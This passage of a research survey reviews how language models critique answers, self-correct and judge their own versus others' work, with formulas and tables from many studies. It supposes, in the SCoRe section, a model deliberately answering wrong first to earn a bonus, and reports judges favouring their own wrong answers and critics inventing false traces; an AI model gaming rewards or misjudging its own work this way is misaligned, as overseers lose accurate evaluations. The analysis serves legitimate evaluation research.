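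*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems and stronger candidates. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent competition problems. One specialised 72-billion-parameter checker scored 78.3 at finding first errors in the ProcessBench solutions but only 37.3 on these.

The study also lets us compare how well models judge whether a whole solution is correct with how well they find its first error. The scores use the same harmonic mean.

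| Evaluator | Verdict on the solution | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

The two GPT-oss models are almost equal on verdicts, but the larger one is 15 points better at finding the error. Greater size may therefore improve a critic in ways that its verdicts don't measure. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion one on both measures.

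The difference between the columns is not a CD gap, because Pandit and colleagues used a different prompt for each task and derived the verdict from labels on individual steps. They counted a solution as judged wrong if the evaluator rejected any step. If the fifth step was wrong and the evaluator rejected only the second, the verdict still counted as correct.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong reason

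*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which studies questions with faulty premises, defines a valid critique as one that identifies a specific flaw and explains it clearly. Testing a critique against that standard requires a record of the real flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides such records for 888 university-level proofs written by models. Experts analysed each proof in full and distinguished fatal errors from easily repaired slips, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one.

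Models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. GPT-oss 120B compared each explanation with the expert's analysis, and human experts agreed with its assessments 96.7% of the time. The middle column of the table counts a rejection only if the explanation and error location the model gave also matched the expert's analysis well enough.

| Evaluator | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound reason | Valid proofs accepted |
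|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound reason. So a correct verdict is a less reliable sign of a correct analysis than Luo and colleagues assumed, at least on proofs this hard. Kong and colleagues also selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so sound explanations are probably rarer here than on ordinary proofs.

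From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose by 8.3 percentage points, but the share rejected with a sound reason rose by only 4.3. This is at least consistent with the 2022 finding that the gap between detecting and explaining flaws was not closing.

Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but over 90% of its correct rejections had a sound reason. Perhaps it objected only to obvious errors, which are also easy to explain. A model that objects more readily will reject some bad proofs by luck. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a poor way to rank critics by itself, since a model could make it small by rarely objecting.

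Claude Opus 4.8 was also better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at writing undergraduate-level proofs (59.0% vs. 54.0%), yet it rejected only about half as many invalid proofs. A model's ability to produce answers can therefore be a poor predictor of its ability to detect flaws.

Evidence outside mathematics is more limited. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges compare correct answers with answers containing a planted error, then checked whether the reasons behind correct verdicts were sound. On a difficult subset, the share of sound reasons ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so these figures can't support a ranking.

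The checker was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It agreed with one human annotator on 91.7% of 120 explanations. It erred only by rejecting explanations that the annotator accepted, mostly ones about omissions.

Checking reasons only where the verdict is right can also make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini gave a sound reason for 75.0% of its correct verdicts, but few of its verdicts were correct. It gave both a correct verdict and a sound reason on only 20.3% of items, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

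Omissions, like the missing video game in the Minecraft summary, were hard even to detect. On a separate set that Li, Liu and colleagues built without using the judges' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 80.8% of the time when the other contained an invented fact, but only 36.7% when the other left out an important qualification. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge on omissions, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 56.7%, but with only 30 such items, that could be luck. To catch an omission, a critic has to notice what is missing, without the suspect phrase that an invented fact would give it to question.

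Critics can also explain flaws that don't exist. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics almost never invented objections to correct answers on the ARC benchmark, but they did on programming problems, in a recognisable way. They traced the program's steps incorrectly and used the false trace to justify their objection. Such a critique looks as specific as a valid one, and a person has to repeat the trace to find the mistake.

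### The missing measurement on current models

No published study appears to have repeated the CD gap measurement on current models. Kong and colleagues provide the closest evidence, but they use proofs from a fixed set instead of each model's own answers, and they don't test whether scores or critiques select better answers.

A repeat would also need a new way to separate the two abilities. The 2022 models could give a probability without writing anything first, but current reasoning models often write a long analysis before their verdict, so their detection may already depend on something close to a critique. Researchers could compare verdicts given without reasoning to critiques written with it, but the gap would then include the effect of the reasoning.

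*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a "critique vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity linked to noticing errors. Strengthening it raised accuracy on the flawed ProcessBench solutions by 5%, without further training. This suggests models carry some information about errors that they don't normally use. In a few cases, including Qwen3 4B, strengthening the vector also lowered accuracy on correct solutions, so part of the gain may come from a greater tendency to label solutions as wrong.

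## Self-correction without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, nobody can reject a mistaken critique before the model acts on it. Revision therefore helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils.

### The condition for a gain

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly at first. When it revises, it has a chance f of fixing a wrong answer and a chance b of spoiling a right one. It fixes (1 − a)f of all answers and spoils ab of them, so its accuracy changes by

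(1 − a)f − ab

If a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers (f) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b), it gains nothing when it starts at 80% accuracy, because out of 100 answers it fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones. At the same rates, a model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 percentage points. One that starts at 95% loses 3.75 points, because it has only 5 wrong answers to fix and 95 right ones to spoil.

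Revision breaks even when the starting accuracy a equals f / (f + b), and helps only when a is lower. A stronger model must therefore spoil far fewer of its right answers to gain from revision. At a starting accuracy of 95%, with f still at 20%, it would have to spoil fewer than 1 in 95, about a fifth of the rate in the example. Its f may also be lower, since the mistakes it still makes are probably the ones it finds hard to detect.

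### Prompted revision and the answer key

Several papers from 2023 reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the method on the same kinds of questions, with and without the correct answers to guide it. In each round, the model wrote a review of its answer and then answered again with that review available.

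| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds at most, guided by answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

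The earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. A program checked each answer against the key and made the model revise only if the answer was wrong. Because right answers were never revised, b was zero and accuracy could not fall, however poor the model's reviews were.

With the key, the model also learned, in effect, that its answer was wrong, which helps a lot on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so after one wrong answer, a model guessing at random among the untried options would find the right one half the time in two more tries. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers with the key, which is not much better than guessing.

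Without the answer key, every model was less accurate after two rounds than at the start. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per set, so its four-point drop in mathematics after the first round represents eight questions, but all the results show a decline. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on 74.7% of the mathematics problems, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and a request to review the answer may lead the model to choose a different option.

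The wording of the self-correction prompt affected how far scores fell, but none of the wordings raised them. After one round, GPT-4 Turbo's score in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with the default prompt, but only to 91.0% with a prompt that asked it to verify its answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues found another flaw in an earlier result on writing text that meets a list of constraints. The review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did, and the apparent self-correction came from those added instructions. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

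The same doubt applies to some results on harmful text. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic language or stereotypes. Its answers improved and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. But this goal was missing from the original request, and the improved answers were compared with those of a model that never received the instruction. Revision may also be safer here than in mathematics, because a model rarely makes a harmless answer harmful by trying to make it more harmless. The same may be true of the revision round in Constitutional AI.

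### Repeated rounds

If f and b stay the same from one round to the next, the formula also predicts what happens when a model keeps revising. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after t rounds:

a_t = U − (1 − f − b)^t · (U − a_0), where U = f / (f + b)

Here a_0 is the initial accuracy, and the limit U is the break-even point from the single-round formula. With f = 20% and b = 5%, each round closes a quarter of the distance to 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, then to about 69%. One that starts at 95% falls to about 91%, then to about 88%. Both approach 80%, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on the initial accuracy.

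The same rates, applied to GPT-4's starting 95.5%, give 91.6% and 88.7% after one and two rounds, very close to the 91.5% and 89.0% that Huang and colleagues measured. This match is only an illustration, because two adjustable rates can fit almost any such decline over two rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict the next four. The predictions closely matched real results for eight models on eight datasets. This is a little surprising, because one would expect models to fix the easy mistakes first, so that f falls in later rounds. The researchers simply repeated the question with the previous answer in view, and the models were either small or from 2023 and 2024, so the rates might behave differently for a reasoning model that writes a detailed critique.

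The theory also explains why an answer key helps so much. The key sets b to zero, which raises the limit to 100%, and any model with some chance of fixing its mistakes reaches that limit if it can keep trying.

### Larger models and training to revise

Saunders and colleagues got better results from revision a year earlier, in 2022, though only with their larger models. Each model revised its own summaries, then used its own rating to choose between the revision and the original. People preferred the larger models' results to their original summaries. The smaller models gained little or nothing, and when they couldn't keep the original, revisions based on critiques made their summaries much worse.

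These results don't contradict the later losses in mathematics. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on revisions written by people, whereas Huang and colleagues only prompted theirs. The option to keep the original also limits b. People had found something to criticise in most summaries, even those from the strongest model, so there was far more room to improve than GPT-4 had on school mathematics.

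Critiques helped the revision only when the model wrote several and picked the one it rated most helpful. With a single critique, revision was no better than when the model saw only the question and its old answer.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded two of Google's Gemini models for revising their answers well. They had first tried training a model to imitate successful corrections, which barely worked. The model learned to correct the kinds of mistakes in its training examples, but it made different mistakes after training and often left its answers unchanged.

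Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by improving its first answer, but also by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. In practice, both answers became more accurate and the gap between them did not grow. The researchers' own method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to revise instead of perfecting its first answer.
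2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus on the second of α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With α = 2, for example, the second answer scores 3 points if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Under this reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model could score higher by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign of this in mathematics, where 60.0% of first answers were correct with or without the bonus.

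The table gives results for one round of revision. Kumar and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems, and the table shows those figures converted into f and b.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, prompted only | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics, imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
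| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Programming, prompted only | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

In mathematics, the model mostly learned to leave correct answers alone. Revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4, and 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The break-even point, the first-answer accuracy above which revision does more harm than good, rose from 24% to 86%, so this model could still lose accuracy on a test where its first answers were 95% correct. In programming, most of the improvement came from fixing more mistakes.

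SCoRe uses an answer key throughout training, but the trained model revises its answers without one. This shows that outside feedback during training can teach a model to correct itself later without any, at least on the same kind of problem.

### Revision inside reasoning models

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often stop partway through their reasoning to recheck a step and redo it. This is also self-correction, but it's hard to compare with a separate round of revision.

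The formula needs a first answer, but a reasoning model checks its work before giving one. An early result in the working may be only a provisional guess, so counting it as a first answer would exaggerate how many mistakes the model fixes. Researchers could turn reasoning off to get a first answer, but then the runs with and without reasoning would differ in all of the working, not only in the checking.

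A separate round at the end doesn't measure how much the earlier checking helped either. By then the model has already removed the mistakes it could find, so a is high and f is probably low. The last round can make the results worse even if the earlier checking improved them a lot.

In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a round on five sets of puzzles and competition mathematics. With Self-Refine, a common method in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy fell from 69% to 61% and o3-mini's from 73% to 70%. The largest drop was on a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0% and changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones, although a model can check such an expression in seconds.

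Some of these losses may have little to do with reasoning. With another revision method, o3-mini's score on the same puzzle fell from 86.7% to exactly 0%, which looks more like a failure to give the answer in the expected format.

Wan and colleagues had more success when the model wrote an abstract description of the problem, listing the variables and constraints, and then used it to produce a new solution without criticising its earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 72% and o3-mini to 78%. This is closer to a second attempt with a better plan than to correcting an error. Two of the five sets have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer adds over three points to the score on that set.

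### Tasks that suit a second look

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested self-correction through prompting alone in five models. The tasks were logic puzzles (SAT), a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBEH), expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and three word games. Averaged over the models, revision helped on every benchmark, but the rates behind the averages, calculated here from the published shares, differ enormously.

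| Model and task | First answer | f | b | Break-even | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 22% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 37% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 88% | 85.1% |

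Revision worked best on the logic puzzles, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and on average they removed about two-thirds of their errors. However, intrinsic self-correction is least necessary on this kind of task, because a short program could do the same check with almost no compute.

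On the expert exam, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points even though it changed 17 of its 27 right answers to wrong ones, because it had 173 wrong answers to retry. The gain reflects its low starting score and doesn't show that the model could recognise a correct answer. Some of the 27 right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

Gemini 3 Pro changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, only 3.5% on the reasoning tasks. But it was already close to its break-even point, so it gained just one point, which was not statistically significant.

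When nothing indicates that an answer is good enough, a model can revise it and make it worse. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly on this game.

Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easily answers to the reasoning tasks can be checked. Tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (rank correlation 0.65). This supports their explanation, though it relies on models' opinions of what models can check. They did not compare revision with sampling several answers, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation alone.

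### The model's own error and someone else's

A model that leaves a mistake in its answer may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but continue without correcting it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

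The *blind spot* compares how often the model still reaches the correct answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

A model has a blind spot if it recovers from errors in its own reply less often than from the same errors in a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, which means they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's.

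Thinking mode improved self-correction more reliably than larger model size did. Without thinking mode, Qwen3 recovered from its own errors 11.7% of the time at 14 billion parameters, 4.5% at 32 billion and 32.8% at 235 billion. With it, all three sizes recovered between 84% and 90% of the time.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain almost no passages where the writer corrects a mistake, while the reasoning that reasoning models write out contains many. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and brought Qwen3's scores with thinking mode off close to its scores with it on.

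These numbers measure f but not b, because every item in the benchmark contains an error. Adding "Wait" after a right answer might lead a model to change it to a wrong one. The main comparison also doesn't test having the model start again without seeing the error, which would often be enough to correct answers to questions as easy as 1 + 1.

The source of the errors also matters, because most came from outside the model, and a model can easily recognise many mistakes that it would never make. Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui showed the same models these errors as if the user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the mistakes a model has the knowledge to catch, but it also means that attributing the mistake to someone else didn't help with about nine in ten of these errors.

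*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, June 2026) points to the same lack of understanding in small models. The study tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters under unusually generous conditions. When a model got a question wrong, it received the correct answer alongside its own faulty reasoning. It wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then used the hint to try again. Only wrong answers were retried, so b was zero.

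With the hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Some of that gain may not come from the hints, because a second try with some randomness corrects a few answers by chance. Models that can't explain their mistake when given the correct answer are unlikely to do so without it.

Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. They were often rambling or repetitive, or continued the problem text. The researchers saw the same pattern in 100 examples of similar difficulty that they checked by hand, which is evidence against the explanation that hard questions produce both long hints and failures. The study limited the text to between 256 and 2,048 tokens, which may have cut reasoning models short, so it is weak evidence about how they perform when they can reason at greater length.

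### The same compute spent on fresh attempts

A round of revision requires at least one more response from the model, and two if it writes a critique first. A user could instead use the same amount of computation to generate fresh answers to the question. Replacing the first answer with a fresh one doesn't change accuracy on average, but several answers allow a majority vote, which helps whenever the right answer is the most common one.

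Huang and colleagues found that models did worse when prompted to revise their answers than when they didn't revise, so any extra attempts that did no harm would have done better than revision. They also tested a more successful method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers and then answer again. On school mathematics, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Mutual criticism | Majority vote |
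|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Answers revised through mutual criticism scored more than six points higher than a single answer, but lower than a vote among the same number of answers. The second round of criticism did not improve the score further.

A model can't take a majority vote over its summaries, because no two are alike. Saunders and colleagues instead had the model write eight new summaries and keep the one it rated least likely to be flawed. This worked about as well as choosing the best of several critiques and revising once, and used roughly the same compute. Writing eight revisions of the original without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better than either. All of these methods depend on the model's ability to judge its own work.

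Training a model to revise its solutions changed the result. Kumar and colleagues found that a majority vote among 32 fresh solutions from the SCoRe model raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 fresh solutions and revised each one once before the vote, accuracy rose by 10.5 points. This is the best evidence that revising a solution can improve accuracy more than writing another fresh one, but it comes from one model, on the kind of mathematics problem it was trained to revise. Revision is also slower, since the model can write all 32 fresh solutions at the same time but must finish a solution before revising it.

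## Measuring whether judges favour their own answers

Like a model revising its own work, a judge comparing its own answer with another model's has to notice when its own is wrong. A judge shows *self-preference* when it chooses its own answers more often than other models'. But a strong model may be right to do this, because its answers may be better.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges score selections made by themselves and by one another. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in favour of its own selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After accounting for quality, the paper found no significant self-preference across the ten judges, though individual judges varied a lot.

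### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

An answer key can separate deserved preference from bias. In the integer example, a judge that wrote answer A (19, correct) and prefers it shows *legitimate* self-preference. If the judge instead wrote answer B (20, wrong) and prefers it to A, its self-preference is *harmful* because B is objectively worse.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, turned this into two measures. Both use only pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong:

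- **Legitimate share:** of the pairs where the judge chooses its own answer, the share where that answer is right.
- **Harmful rate:** of the pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong, the share where the judge chooses it anyway.

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate at the same time. Suppose its own answer is right in 80 of 100 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 76 of those 80 and in 14 of the other 20. It chooses its own answer 90 times in total, so its legitimate share is 76/90, or 84%. Its harmful rate is 14/20, or 70%.

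The researchers tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and a set of short programming problems. Judges gave their verdicts without reasoning. They saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

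| Judge | Own answer chosen, mathematics | Legitimate share, mathematics | Harmful rate, mathematics | Harmful rate, exam questions | Harmful rate, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.3% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
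| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6% | 90.5% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 70.9% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. This preference was justified, since these models were also more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). In mathematics, when only one answer was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was correct 97.3% of the time.

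The harmful rate also tends to rise with ability, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 family. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong and its opponent got right, it still chose its own answer 86.2% of the time. But Gemma's harmful rate falls slightly with size on two of the three tasks, and the later Llama 3.3 70B has a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics and programming but a much higher one on exam questions.

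These rates are averages over the seven opponents, and they hide large differences between them. On exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one every time when the opponent was Llama 3.2 1B, but only 20.7% of the time when it was GPT-4o. When a very weak model is right and a strong one is wrong, the weak model may have guessed and explained its answer badly. A judge that doesn't know the correct answer then has some reason to prefer the strong model's answer.

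The harmful rates also seem to exclude ties. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's on 6 of the 500 problems (1.2%), yet its harmful rate against GPT-4o is 36.3%. Six choices could give that rate only if GPT-4o had been right and Qwen wrong on about 16 problems, which is implausibly few. If the harmful rates do exclude ties, a judge that guessed would score about 50%, and it would be misleading to compare the 86.2% with the 55.2% in the first column, as Chen, Wei and colleagues do.

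### Fewer mistakes, but harder to dislodge

A stronger judge can have a higher harmful rate and still wrongly favour itself on fewer questions, because it makes fewer mistakes. In an invented example, a weaker judge answers 40% of questions wrongly and prefers its own answer in half of those cases, so it wrongly favours itself on 20% of all questions. A stronger judge answers only 10% wrongly and prefers its own answer in 70% of those cases, or 7% of all questions. The example assumes that the opponent is right whenever the judge's own answer is wrong.

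The second judge is clearly better overall, but it rejects only 30% of its own wrong answers, while the weaker judge rejects 50%.

Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate in almost every comparison by Chen, Wei and colleagues. They first had the same judges reason step by step, then tested models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

| Judge and task | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning model |
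|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, exam questions | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, programming | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Only the first two columns isolate the effect of reasoning, because they use the same model. The long-reasoning models have different weights and judged their own answers, which contained different mistakes. Long reasoning helped least on exam questions, where o3-mini had also gained little on JudgeBench.

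Newer judges still show self-preference on checkable tasks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass each of 5,685 tests. They divided how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, but its ratio was 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 95% accurate and had a ratio of 1.8.

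A judge that makes few mistakes about other models can reach a ratio of 20 more easily. If GPT-5 wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures, for instance, it would reach that ratio by wrongly passing 20% of its own. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference.

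### Questions that are hard to answer and hard to judge

The harmful rate has its own confound, question difficulty, because it covers only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a question may guess or pick the answer that reads better, whoever wrote it, as on JudgeBench. Similarly, the tests that GPT-5's programs fail may be the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

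Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer loses to an opponent's, according to the answer key or other reference labels.
2. Record the probability that the judge chooses its own answer over the opponent's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also loses to the same opponent, and record the probability again.
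4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In the integer example, suppose the judge wrote answer B (20) and chooses it over A with 60% probability. The researchers would replace B with another model's wrong answer, such as 18. If the judge chooses 18 over A with 55% probability, the excess is only 5 percentage points, and most of the judge's preference for B did not come from having written it.

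The researchers applied this control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured on inferior answers exceeded the control. In half the experiments, self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

The results behind that average vary with model size. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on exam questions, which have an answer key, and on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, where other models decided which answer was better. All the AlpacaEval figures are for comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B.

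| Judge | Exam questions, own wrong answer chosen | Excess over control | AlpacaEval, own worse answer chosen | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | – | – | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | – | – |

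The largest judges distinguish their own bad answers from other models' bad answers, but the smallest hardly do. About 31% of Qwen2.5 72B's measured self-preference remains on exam questions, three times the overall average. Llama 3.3 70B has an excess of 23.3 points on exam questions but −3.8 on mathematics, so size alone doesn't predict the result. Qwen2.5 72B's excess of 20.0 points on mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers.

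Some of the remaining excess may reflect quality, because the control requires only that both answers lose to the same opponent, and a large model's wrong answer may be better argued than a small model's. When Roytburg and colleagues used only answers from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the excess, averaged over the three checkable tasks, fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. The standard errors are about 4 points, so only the 72B model's excess is clearly above zero.

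The evidence that reasoning helps is also weaker under this control. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B had a larger excess with step-by-step reasoning (18.4 points) than without it (−2.8), and Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the benefit is inconsistent. Their published results are a little more favourable to reasoning than that conclusion suggests, since the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons. But the runs with reasoning cover many more wrong answers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the runs without it. Reasoning can also lower the harmful rate just by making a judge more accurate about all answers, including its own.

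There is good evidence that, on checkable tasks, strong judges prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are right, and that part of the harmful rate comes from the difficulty of the questions. The claim that larger judges are more biased towards their own wrong answers is less secure, because it depends heavily on results from the Qwen2.5 family.

### Open-ended tasks

Nobody can look up which of two travel posts is better, so studies of open-ended tasks use other judges in place of an answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 into a "gold judgement". Their measure is

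DBG score = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (gold judges' win rate for the same answers)

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. If a judge picks its own answers as winners 60% of the time and the gold judges pick them 55% of the time, its DBG score is 5 points.

On 500 AlpacaEval requests, the score fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, which seems to contradict the results on checkable tasks.

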